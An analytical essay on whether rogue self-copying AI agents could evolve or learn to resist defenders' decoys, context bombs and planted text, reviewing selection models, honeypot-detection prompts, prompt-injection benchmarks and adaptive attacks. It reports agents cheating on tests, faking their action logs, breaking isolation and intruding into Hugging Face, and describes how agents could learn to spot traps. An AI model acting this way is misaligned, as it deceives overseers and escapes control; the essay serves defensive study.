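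Boudry next answered, in *What Does AI Want?*, that an AI model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That is a good objection to claims about chatbots, but it doesn't apply to a rogue AI agent, which by definition makes its own copies. If a decoy fools the agent and a defender shuts it down, the agent can't make any more copies.

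Boudry would probably agree. He thinks it plausible that self-copying AI will get loose at some point, supports a ban on releasing it, and expects that attempts to eradicate it would favour agents that are harder to destroy. So the two sides mostly agree that selection could act on a population of such agents, but they differ over how soon one might exist and how much harm it could do.

Breeding and ecosystem evolution could also overlap. A criminal gang that chooses which version of its agent to release is a breeder. Defenders, by contrast, influence which agents survive but don't control which ones reproduce, and they don't want the survivors to become resistant. Charles Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for the way people alter a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. Repeated trapping could change rogue agents in a similar way.

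Müller and colleagues make the stronger claim that attempts to control evolvable AI, like the use of antibiotics, will select for the ability to circumvent them "unless 100% efficient". Boudry quotes this passage approvingly, but it goes too far as a general rule. Selection also requires heritable differences in that ability, and exact copies of an agent have none. In addition, an agent that is better at avoiding traps must gain more from this than it loses in other ways.

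### A worked example

A standard formula from population genetics shows how these gains and losses add up. Let p be the share of agents that are resistant, wR the fitness of a resistant agent, and wS the fitness of a susceptible one. After one round of survival and copying, the resistant share is:

p' = p·wR / (p·wR + (1−p)·wS)

The numerator counts the copies that resistant agents leave, and the denominator counts the copies that all agents leave. In the earlier example of 100 agents and a planted password, 8 agents had a fitness of 10 and the other 92 had a fitness of about 0.2. The formula gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent, which matches the 80 agents in the second generation. Each round multiplies the odds of picking a resistant agent by wR/wS, so only the ratio of the two fitnesses affects the result, not their individual values.

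In Tracebit's July test of context bombs, Kimi completed at least one attack in 22 per cent of runs with a bomb, and DeepSeek did so in 13 per cent. A hypothetical population might start evenly split between the two models, with copies always inheriting their parent's model and a bomb in every target. At these rates, Kimi's share would rise to 63 per cent after one round, 74 after two, 83 after three, 89 after four and 93 after five. The worm averaged about five generations in a week, so this shift could take about a week.

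The order was reversed in clean accounts, where Kimi completed an attack in 80 per cent of runs and DeepSeek in 100 per cent. If no targets had traps, Kimi would fall to 25 per cent of the population after five rounds. If a share t of targets had traps, Kimi's average success rate would be 0.22t + 0.80(1−t), and DeepSeek's would be 0.13t + 1.00(1−t). The two rates are equal when t is about 0.69.

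| Targets with a trap | Kimi's average success | DeepSeek's average success | Kimi's share after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 51% | 57% | 37% |
| 69% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 28% | 22% | 78% |
| All | 22% | 13% | 93% |

On these figures, if defenders trapped half of all targets, their control would be far from perfect, but Kimi, the more resistant model, would still lose ground. Kimi is 9 percentage points ahead on trapped targets and 20 points behind on clean ones, so it would gain ground only if it met more than two trapped targets for every clean one.

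The 69 per cent threshold does not estimate any real-world quantity. With about 15 runs per model in each condition, the 9-point gap amounts to one or two runs, and the true difference could easily be zero or favour DeepSeek. Kimi and DeepSeek also come from different companies and are not variants of one agent, so Kimi's poorer results in clean accounts may be unrelated to its resistance to the bomb.

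The calculation also assumes that the number of copies an agent leaves is proportional to its success rate. Tracebit's experiment can't confirm this, because its agents didn't copy themselves. The worm offers some support, because it installed a working copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. But Tracebit counted any completed attack as a success, including minor ones that might not give an agent anywhere to run. And if defenders responded to each decoy's alarm before the agent could copy itself, both models would have a fitness close to zero and the difference between them would hardly matter.

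A resistant variant can also take over a population that is dying out. Suppose there are 50 Kimi agents and 50 DeepSeek agents, every target has a trap, and each success leaves three copies. A Kimi agent then leaves 0.66 copies on average and a DeepSeek agent 0.39. After five rounds, about six Kimi agents remain and the DeepSeek line has probably disappeared. Kimi's share has risen to 93 per cent, but the population has shrunk from 100 to about 7. Kimi agents would need to leave more than 4.5 copies per success to maintain their numbers. Defenders therefore need to know both how many agents are left and what share of them resist.

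The formula also leaves out chance, which matters most when a variant is new. Geneticists often model chance with the Moran process, in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, so the population stays the same size. Suppose 19 of 20 agents are susceptible and one is resistant, with the same advantage that Kimi has over DeepSeek when traps are everywhere. In this model, the resistant agent's descendants eventually take over about 41 per cent of the time and die out the other 59 per cent, even though they are fitter.

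### What resistance might cost an agent

None of these experiments directly measured how much resistance reduces fitness. Measuring that would require two versions of one agent, identical except for the resistance, to compete on a network without traps. The worm does give some idea of where the reduction would come from.

For at least four of the worm's 33 targets, the agent had to find a password somewhere else before it could get in. Agents that ignored half the passwords they found, like the resistant ones in the example of 100 agents, would have failed to get into some of those targets. An agent that could tell real passwords from fake ones would avoid this loss, but indiscriminate caution is probably much easier to acquire.

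An agent that stopped to verify each file or password would make more calls to its model and reproduce more slowly. The worm already made hundreds of calls for each target and needed about five days to reach half the network. If ordinary agents doubled in number every three days and cautious ones every four, a population that started with equal numbers of each would be only one-third cautious after 12 days, even though both kinds had grown.

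A more capable model might spot decoys with less extra checking. But capable models tend to be large, and a self-copying agent has to find machines that can run them. Guan and colleagues chose a model that fits on a single graphics processor, and only 5 of the 33 machines in their network were set up to have one. Copies on the other machines had to send their queries elsewhere. An agent that depended on a much larger model would have fewer machines to run on, however good it was at recognising decoys.

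These disadvantages could shrink as hardware improves or if an operator finds a more efficient way to make an agent cautious. If a disadvantage disappeared, so would the threshold it creates. For example, if Kimi had matched DeepSeek's 100 per cent in clean accounts, even a small share of trapped targets would have favoured it.

### Resistance in digital organisms

Researchers have watched resistance evolve in software, though in much simpler programs than AI agents. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a virtual computer in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and did little except copy itself. Tierra introduced random errors and removed old and faulty programs when memory filled up.

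Parasites soon appeared. One was only 45 instructions long and had lost the copying part of the program, so it used its neighbours' copying instructions. Later, some hosts that were 79 instructions long proved resistant. Ray tested this by running the parasite alongside different hosts. It survived indefinitely with the original program, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles, but with a resistant host it reproduced a little and then died out.

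The resistance didn't last. A 51-instruction parasite, one step away from the 45-instruction version, could live with the resistant host. Ray tried 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could. Nobody had designed the resistance or the way around it, and none of the programs could reason about what was happening.

Boudry notes that Müller and colleagues use Tierra as an example of ecosystem evolution, and that it ran in a sealed environment. Tierra differs from a population of rogue agents in more important ways. Ray designed its programming language so that programs could often survive random changes, whereas a random change to ordinary software usually does nothing or breaks it. Tierra also ran for far more than five generations. An AI agent's prompt probably tolerates changes better than ordinary code, since a model can usually understand instructions with a few words altered.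 Small changes to prompts could therefore produce a range of working variants, but no experiment like Ray's has shown that selection among them would lead to resistance.

An experiment in Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, more closely resembles the problem of traps. Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2020) describe it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to study evolution without letting the programs get any faster at copying themselves. The system measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

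This worked for a while, but then copying speeds in the main population began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they detected those inputs. They appeared dead in the test but copied themselves faster than their ancestors in the main population.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs were as random as those in the main environment, and programs could no longer use them to recognise the test. The speeds still kept rising. Some programs now used the random inputs to decide whether to perform the tasks that earned them extra processing time. A program that performed the tasks half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could speed up later, even though it could not tell the test from the real environment. The agents that ignored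 half the passwords they found would get past a decoy in the same way, without being any better at recognising one.

Each mutant was tested only once, and if it passed, it was free to copy itself. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent in the main environment. He removed any program that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors had.

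## Could agents learn to recognise traps without any selection?

Selection cannot act on identical copies of an agent, but the copies can still learn, because their behavior depends on the text in their prompts and memory as well as on their weights. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) measured how much difference such text can make, using an attack program of the same name that they built for the purpose. A language model chooses which services on a network to probe, ordinary software carries out the probes, and the model then judges whether each service is real or a decoy.

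Three open-weight models attacked 11 network setups, each with a different combination of services. Each model attacked each setup 12 times with each of two prompts, for a total of 396 runs per prompt. (The 1,544 reports that Cordeiro and colleagues analysed also include runs of two other attack tools.) One prompt left the model to interpret the results of its probes. The other identified which results were known signs of a decoy and included a rule for classifying them. Everything else stayed the same.

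| Type of decoy | Identified without the explanations | Identified with them |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Web page | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (over 99%) |
| Industrial equipment | 9 of 648 (1%) | 623 of 648 (96%) |
| All decoys | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |

In both groups, the probes found at least one of the signs in nearly every case. The models without the explanations therefore had the evidence but mostly failed to interpret it. They did best on common services such as remote login, probably because their training data contained more about these services.

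The explanations did not make the models suspicious of everything. The tests included one real service, a remote login, which the models wrongly called a decoy in 1 of 142 judgements with the explanations and 7 of 142 without them. The drop could be chance, but there is no sign of an increase. Cordeiro and colleagues had no real industrial equipment to test, so they could not measure how often a model would mistake it for a decoy.

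People supplied all the knowledge in the better prompt. Security researchers had discovered the signs and published them over several years, and Cordeiro and colleagues matched them to the three decoy programs in the test. The experiment therefore shows that a lesson about decoys is easy for an agent to carry, since it fits into a prompt that the agent can copy with the rest of its harness. There is no evidence from the experiment that agents would find the lesson themselves, or that it would help them with a decoy nobody had studied.

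When the models without help identified a decoy, they could usually point to a way its responses differed from a real service's. Cordeiro and colleagues did not test whether an agent could write down such an observation and use it the next time.

The researchers did test a simpler warning. At the end of each run, they asked the model for its next move twice, the second time telling it that decoys were present. After the warning, models without the explanations dropped 23 per cent of the targets they had planned to attack, and those with the explanations dropped 40 per cent. Some of the dropped targets were real, so part of this caution was a mistake.

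### How fast agents can share what they know

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 provide the best evidence on how lessons spread. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

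OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages. Between July 8 and July 13 they shared more than 70,000 messages and files, including questions, results, programs and stolen passwords. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same internal model.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat. Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a method for getting the answer to any task in the test, and another later confirmed that it worked. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had this general cheat within four hours. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

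The agents mostly learned how to pass a test, and nobody was setting traps for them, so none of this was resistance to manipulation. But a warning about a decoy could spread in the same ways, some of which are surprisingly effective.

An agent can inherit a lesson from another agent that did not create it. The agent that started the message board handed its work over about ten hours later to a separate agent that happened to have the same task and a much larger budget. This successor asked for notes, received a compressed file of findings, and skipped an investigation listed as complete in the notes. It then assigned work to hundreds of other agents.

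Techniques spread quickly too. On the afternoon of July 9, one agent announced that it could make the record of its actions show false output, and posted the code. By the end of the day at least 30 agents had done the same, though some may have found a method on their own. Useful habits spread more slowly when other agents had no reason to notice them. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, and nobody wrote to it. Another agent had the same idea five hours later, apparently independently, and this time the practice spread. One agent copied it seven minutes after a new mailbox appeared.

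The agents could learn from one another's failures. One volunteered for an experiment that might crash it and told the others what it was about to do. It never reported back, and over the next ten minutes the others concluded that it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Other agents left programs running to send back information about the scoring after the agents had stopped.

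The survivors in a population of rogue agents could learn from a decoy's victims in the same way. The crashed agent's silence was informative because the others knew its plan. If an agent disappears without telling anyone what it was doing, the survivors learn only that something went wrong.

Mistakes also spread. A published description of the test led the agents to believe that an automated marker would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn more about the marker.

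Another false belief did not last. One agent decided, on very little evidence, that the machines restarted on a regular schedule, and predicted the next restart. When the prediction failed, others soon rejected the theory. The agents could check this theory by waiting for the predicted restart. They couldn't check their belief about the marker in this way, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and never saw its mark. Warnings about decoys might be similarly hard to check, because an agent that avoids a suspected decoy doesn't find out whether it was one.

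The agents came closest to resistance on July 13, after one of them accidentally posted a message under another's name. They began to sign messages cryptographically, and within about an hour some were checking the signatures. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had sent a total of 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures would help a population reject messages forged by defenders, but would not protect it from an honest agent that had believed a false document.

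If agents keep their lessons only in shared notes, erasing the notes should erase the lessons. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, when it replaced the system that hosted it. The next large group of agents started on the evening of July 7 and were leaving each other messages again by late the following afternoon. OpenAI has said that agents used such boards in training from May onwards, so training might have built the habit of leaving messages into their weights. The investigation did not examine this.

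Rogue agents might not share information as easily as OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI's agents all used one company system, most ran the same model, and they had the same goal. Agents scattered across stolen machines would have to set up their own channel, which defenders could look for and close. Some details of the incident are also uncertain, because the investigators had to reconstruct many of the times and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

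### What agents learn from their own notes

An agent without a shared channel has only its own experience and whatever notes it inherits. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) ran 320 trials in which agents received a harmful task in a message from another agent. The agents' records of past experience reported success, failure or one of each. Agents with a record of success were more likely to go along with the task, and agents with a record of failure were less likely to.

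This effect was larger than any warning label's in the study, although the strongest labels reduced compliance by 56 to 61 percentage points when the message's true origin was shown. Agents with one memory of each kind mostly behaved as if they had no memory. Han wrote the memories, so the study tested how agents use a lesson but not how they would form one.

For a rogue agent, learning the right lesson could be the harder part. An agent that takes a planted password from a decoy may well record a success, and Han's results suggest that this would make the agent easier to fool next time. If defenders shut the agent down immediately, it records nothing.

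Accurate records can offer some protection. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that it is much harder to plant a false record in an agent's memory when the memory already holds correct records about the same subject. With such records in place, attempts on an agent running GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 25 per cent of the time.

But an agent designed to learn from experience can also be unusually gullible. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports testing prompt injection on several agents with long-term memory. The injections almost always failed against most of them, but worked 92 per cent of the time against ExpeL, which draws general lessons by comparing its successful and failed attempts. This method led ExpeL to treat the authoritative tone of an injected instruction as a reason to follow it. ExpeL is only one of several designs, so the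 result does not show that learning generally makes agents gullible.

Notes can also preserve the defender's falsehoods. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) caused AI assistants to store false memories about their users by hiding text in documents. The document was absent from later sessions, but when an assistant retrieved a false memory during a related task that involved taking actions, it acted on the memory in 60 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A rogue agent that copied its notes to its offspring would pass on any falsehoods in them along with its warnings.

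### Agents that revise their prompts

Instructions in an agent's prompt can cover every encounter, unlike a note about a single one. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several prompt changes meant to protect assistants from false memories. Without protection, their attack planted a false memory about the user between 64 and nearly 100 per cent of the time on six models. With a plain warning written by hand, the rate was still above 85 per cent on four of them.

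They then used GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing how earlier versions performed. Without any change to the models' weights, the revised prompts cut the rate to between 0 and 6 per cent on all six models, and the assistants still saved memories when users asked.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in simpler warnings. A delayed attack planted a memory in all 2,520 runs, and it still succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time when warnings were added to the prompt. A "memory sandbox", which restricted the agent's tools instead of adding to its instructions, reduced this to 11.1 per cent. Together with the Rouxii results, these experiments suggest that telling an agent to be careful protects it much less than telling it exactly what to look for or changing what its software allows.

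Pulipaka and colleagues knew which memories were false, so they could score each new version of a prompt, and GEPA could build on the better ones. A rogue agent revising its own prompt would have to work out for itself which of its past decisions had been mistakes.

The improvement also depended on the attack staying much the same. When Pulipaka and colleagues redesigned the attack against the revised prompts, its success rate rose from 6 to 65 per cent on Kimi and from under 1 to about 25 per cent on DeepSeek. It stayed at 15 per cent or lower on the other four models.

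### Agents that retrain themselves

Retraining can teach an agent things that are hard to put into words, but agents that train themselves don't necessarily become more careful. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines several systems that improve through their own experience. One learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks chosen to correct its recent failures. It avoided phishing sites (fake websites designed to steal information) before this training, but clicked on them afterwards.

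A fake website is similar to a decoy, since both rely on the visitor taking them for the real thing. The agent had become better at its tasks but easier to fool. A likely reason is that the training rewarded finished tasks and did nothing to maintain the agent's caution. Rogue agents that trained themselves to spread faster could lose their caution in the same way.

Agents that looked for new tools online failed to recognise and reject malicious ones nearly 93 per cent of the time, even with leading models of 2025. A tool can give an agent a new ability without retraining, but defenders can also put traps in tools.

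One result suggests that agents could instead become harder to stop. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work, then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of such requests before collecting the strategies and 54.4 per cent afterwards. The strategies in its prompt caused this drop without any change to its weights.

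Context bombs work by making a model refuse, so an agent could become less vulnerable to them through experience unrelated to traps. This is uncertain because Shao and colleagues tested direct requests for harmful code, whereas a context bomb is text that the agent comes across during other work. The same agent might also be no better, or even worse, at spotting a planted password.

### Human operators

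A criminal who runs a group of agents can do things that the agents can't easily do themselves. The operator can compare many runs, including those that ended suddenly, and look for what they had in common. The operator can also read security research, ask other criminals, and replace the model. In Tracebit's July tests, different subjects stopped different companies' models, so an operator might get past a context bomb by changing models without discovering what had stopped the first one.

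Cordeiro and colleagues put published knowledge about three decoy programs into a prompt and raised identification from 19 to 97 per cent without training a model. This in effect measured what a well-read operator could achieve. The exercise took expertise, but anyone who obtained the finished prompt could use it.

Such knowledge can stay useful for a long time, because many defenders neglect their decoys. Developers can remove a known sign from a decoy program, but decoys already running keep the sign until their owners update them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey that identified 7,605 decoys on the internet, 27 per cent of which had not been updated for more than 31 months.

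Operators first have to notice that they are losing agents. An agent that works for long periods without supervision may send back few records, and one that defenders have cut off sends none. The operators of Skynet, the criminal agent that Symantec caught, let it run unsupervised for long periods, so they could have lost many copies before investigating.

OpenAI's response to its own agents gives a rough idea of how long people take to notice a problem, make a change and resume, although OpenAI was trying to contain the agents and had far more resources than most criminals. The process took about three days. The agents caused an outage on July 4, a security investigation began on July 5, and OpenAI replaced the affected system on July 6 and approved new experiments on July 7. The changes did not stop the next group of agents from communicating.

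A population with no human operator would lose this channel, but AI developers could still change it indirectly through the models they release.

### How the channels compare

| Channel | Speed in the available evidence | Who inherits the lesson | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own notes | Available in the next session, or to the next copy | Copies that receive the notes | Warnings about particular traps, and planted falsehoods |
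| Messages between agents | Minutes to hours | Any agent that reads them, related or not | Warnings, programs, plans and mistaken beliefs |
| A revised prompt | Immediate once written, but finding a good one takes repeated trials | Every copy that receives the new prompt | Explanations and rules that apply to many targets |
| Retrained weights | Slowest for an agent working alone, since it needs data and hardware | Copies that carry the new weights | Skills and habits that are hard to write down, including bad ones |
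| A human operator | About three days in OpenAI's case | Every agent the operator can still update | Outside knowledge, new filters or a different model |

The first three channels carry text, which makes them far quicker than selection. If a share q of a population had Rouxii's explanations in their prompts, and the rest had none, the whole population would identify this share of the decoys:

0.97q + 0.19(1 − q)

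The figure is 19 per cent when no agents have explanations, 58 per cent when half have them and 89 per cent when nine-tenths do. No agent has to be copied or shut down for this to happen. In the earlier calculation with Kimi and DeepSeek, selection took five rounds of copying to make Kimi dominant, and the population then avoided traps only as well as Kimi had at the start.

Someone still has to discover a lesson before agents can be taught it. Cordeiro and colleagues gave their models a lesson that people had already worked out. The Hugging Face agents found lessons and spread them unaided, but those lessons were about a test, and the agents got an important part of it wrong. None of these experiments followed a group of agents that met a decoy, worked out what it was, and warned other agents in time for them to avoid it.

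## Does resistance to known tricks carry over to new ones?

AI developers repeatedly manipulate their own models and train them to resist. Defenders' traps might accidentally teach rogue agents the same resistance, so developers' results are the closest available evidence on whether a system that has learned to resist one set of tricks will also resist new ones.

This research studies the reverse situation, in which the model works for an ordinary user and a criminal plants an injected instruction in an email or web page it will read. To find weaknesses, developers use red-teamers, who are people or programs that play the criminal's part. A defender who plants text for a rogue AI agent is in the red-teamer's position, and the agent is in that of the model developers are trying to protect.

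### Training a model on attacks against itself

Adversarial training has a simple mathematical goal:

min over θ of E_x [ max over a in A of L(θ, x, a) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a task, a is a planted text, and A is the set of all texts an attacker could plant. The loss, L, is high when the model obeys the planted text or fails at its task. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging text for each task. E_x averages the result over tasks, and the outer part minimizes this average over the weights.

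Nobody can search every possible text, so developers test a sample of attacks. The worst attack in the sample can't do more damage than the worst possible attack, so the loss they measure may be far below the true one. Suppose three tricks work on a model and the red-teamers find two of them. Training could reduce the loss on both to zero, which would give the model a perfect score even though the third trick might still work as well as before.

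One way to widen the sample is to keep producing new attacks as the model improves. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this by training a red-teaming model, also called GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacked. Each round starts with a task, such as searching the web, and a goal for GPT-Red, such as stealing a password. GPT-Red can alter only a small part of what the target model reads. It tries several texts on the target, sees what happens and submits one. Automatic checks reject any text that a real criminal could not have planted.

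The target then continues its task from the point where it reads the text. GPT-Red earns a reward if the text achieves its goal, and the target earns one for ignoring the text and finishing the task. Training adjusts both models' weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Once the target resists a trick, GPT-Red has to find another to earn rewards.

Even this method covers only the attacks that GPT-Red finds. In early trials with a single target, the red-teaming model often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and adding more targets made its attacks more varied. Some of the strongest attacks, which imitate the target's own reasoning, appeared only late in training. GPT-5.1, which had not trained against strong automated red-teamers, resisted 5.2 per cent of attacks of this kind, compared with 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6, which had.

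That was a known trick by the time GPT-5.6 faced it. To test resistance to less familiar attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left some groups of tasks out of the training, including all the coding tasks. GPT-5.6's resistance on these tests rose to between just over 50 and 89 per cent, so much of it carried over. But GPT-Red wrote both the weaker and the stronger attacks, and an unrelated red-teamer might have found more weaknesses.

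A trap that defenders reuse unchanged is like a fixed sample of attacks, and would probably teach rogue agents only narrow resistance. If defenders kept inventing new traps, the variety might teach more general resistance, but it would still be a poor substitute for OpenAI's training. GPT-Red's targets got a score after every attempt, whereas a rogue agent may never find out that a decoy fooled it. OpenAI also used roughly as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its recent GPT-5 models.

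### How often injections work on current models

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a safety report that came out with the model in July 2026, compares several models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,130 attacks spread over 28 scenarios. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, which come from The Space Lab and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

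| Model and developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent.

Anthropic's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injections, which arrive in a message to the model rather than in a document it reads. Wallace and colleagues report that fewer than 4 per cent of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 through such documents succeeded. Yet in Anthropic's comparison, Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5, against which attacks succeeded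 within 15 attempts 20.8 per cent of the time.

The results may be consistent. The tests count successes differently, and Anthropic was publishing results for a competitor's model. GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so there may have been less left to gain. Still, we would expect this pattern if much of what GPT-5.6 learned was specific to GPT-Red's attacks.

Results for a single model can vary just as widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest, run by Gray Swan with AI companies and UK AISI, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. Usually an attack counted as successful only if the model also hid it from the user. The success rate was lowest for Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent, and highest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent.

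Those averages include many weak attacks. Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model, and 2.5 per cent of them worked on Opus 4.5. A separate Gray Swan test used only very strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, these succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100.

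If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The real figures are lower, which suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks, or attacks in some situations, so repeating an attack won't necessarily make it succeed.

Developers and defenders would also draw different conclusions from the same score. A company whose assistant reads thousands of emails a day has reason to worry about a 2 per cent failure rate, because a criminal may need only one success. A defender facing 1,000 rogue agents needs to fool nearly all of them, and at that rate a trap would catch about 20, which would make little difference. Injected instructions can therefore fail to control a population of rogue agents even when the model they run on is too easy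 to manipulate for a bank to trust.

### Attacks designed to beat a defence

Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks often fail against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attacks. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people, and got past most of the defences over 90 per cent of the time.

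A rogue agent could carry protections like these in its weights or its harness:

| Where the protection sits | Example | Attacks that succeeded in the adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | MetaSecAlign, trained on known attacks | 96%, up from 2% on a standard set |
| Prompt | Two ways of emphasising the user's task | Over 95%, up from as little as 1% on a standard set |
| A filter that checks incoming text | Four commercial or research filters | Over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
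| A hidden check for manipulation | MELON | 76% by attackers who did not know of the check, 95% by attackers who did |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. In earlier work on image recognition, they note, the only adversarial training that gave meaningful protection generated new attacks during training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it had searched. They did not limit the attackers' computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could fail rather than how much effort that would take.

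Resistance may not even carry over from one way of delivering an attack to another. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes how Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models. Single messages got past Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 3.6 per cent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 2.7 per cent. When attackers could spread an attack over a conversation, the rates rose to 16.2 and 24.7 per cent. The models that did best against single messages did not consistently do best in conversations.

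All these models and defences predate the latest round of training. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, tested newer ones. Recent Gemini models fall for less than 1 per cent of attacks replayed from the Gray Swan contest, so the Google team built a stronger red-teamer. It used 16 AI agents working in pairs, which shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The agents tried to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to its task, so a model could not pass simply by recognising that an action was dangerous.

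| Target model | Open weights | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | After 320 tries | Score on a hacking benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | No | 87% | 66% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | No | 34% | 10% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | 5% | 1% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | Yes | 1% | 1% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | Yes | 1% | 1% | 24.7% |

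Gemini 4 Argon also powered the red-teaming agents in these runs. When weaker Gemini models attacked instead, Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 tries, so a perfect score could mean only that the attackers were too weak. Kurakin and colleagues did not test Claude or GPT models, and they switched off the protections Google normally adds outside the Gemini models.

The red-teaming agents also improved with experience. In one comparison, they began with no list of strategies and attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted 35 per cent of scenarios after 150 tries. When the agents could add to the list after each success and use it in later scenarios, Gemini resisted 5 per cent. If rogue agents and defenders both learned from their encounters, the rogue agents would not necessarily learn faster than the defenders.

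Defenders could not easily repeat this against a live rogue agent, which is unlikely to stay around for 320 tries. But if the agent runs on an open-weight model, they can download the same model and practise on it in private. Even so, an attack that works once may not work again. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time.

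### Obeying and believing

A developer can protect a model from injected instructions with a rule about who may give orders. OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy, ranks the sources of text that a model reads, with web pages, files and other tool outputs at the bottom. The model should not follow an order from a lower source if it conflicts with an order from a higher one, and it doesn't have to work out whether the text from the lower source is true.

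The rule therefore does not help against a planted password. An intruding agent can spot one only by checking it against evidence that the defender does not control, or by knowing what such decoys look like, as Rouxii's models did once their prompt explained the signs.

OpenAI's description of GPT-Red's training includes little that would teach a model to doubt what it reads. The target model earned its reward by ignoring planted orders and completing its task. When GPT-Red replaced an image in a document, the rules required it to preserve the facts that the task depended on. A rogue agent running on GPT-5.6 would therefore have had a lot of practice at refusing planted orders and perhaps very little at spotting planted facts. This practice wouldn't necessarily protect it from a context bomb either, because a context bomb can work without the agent obeying it.

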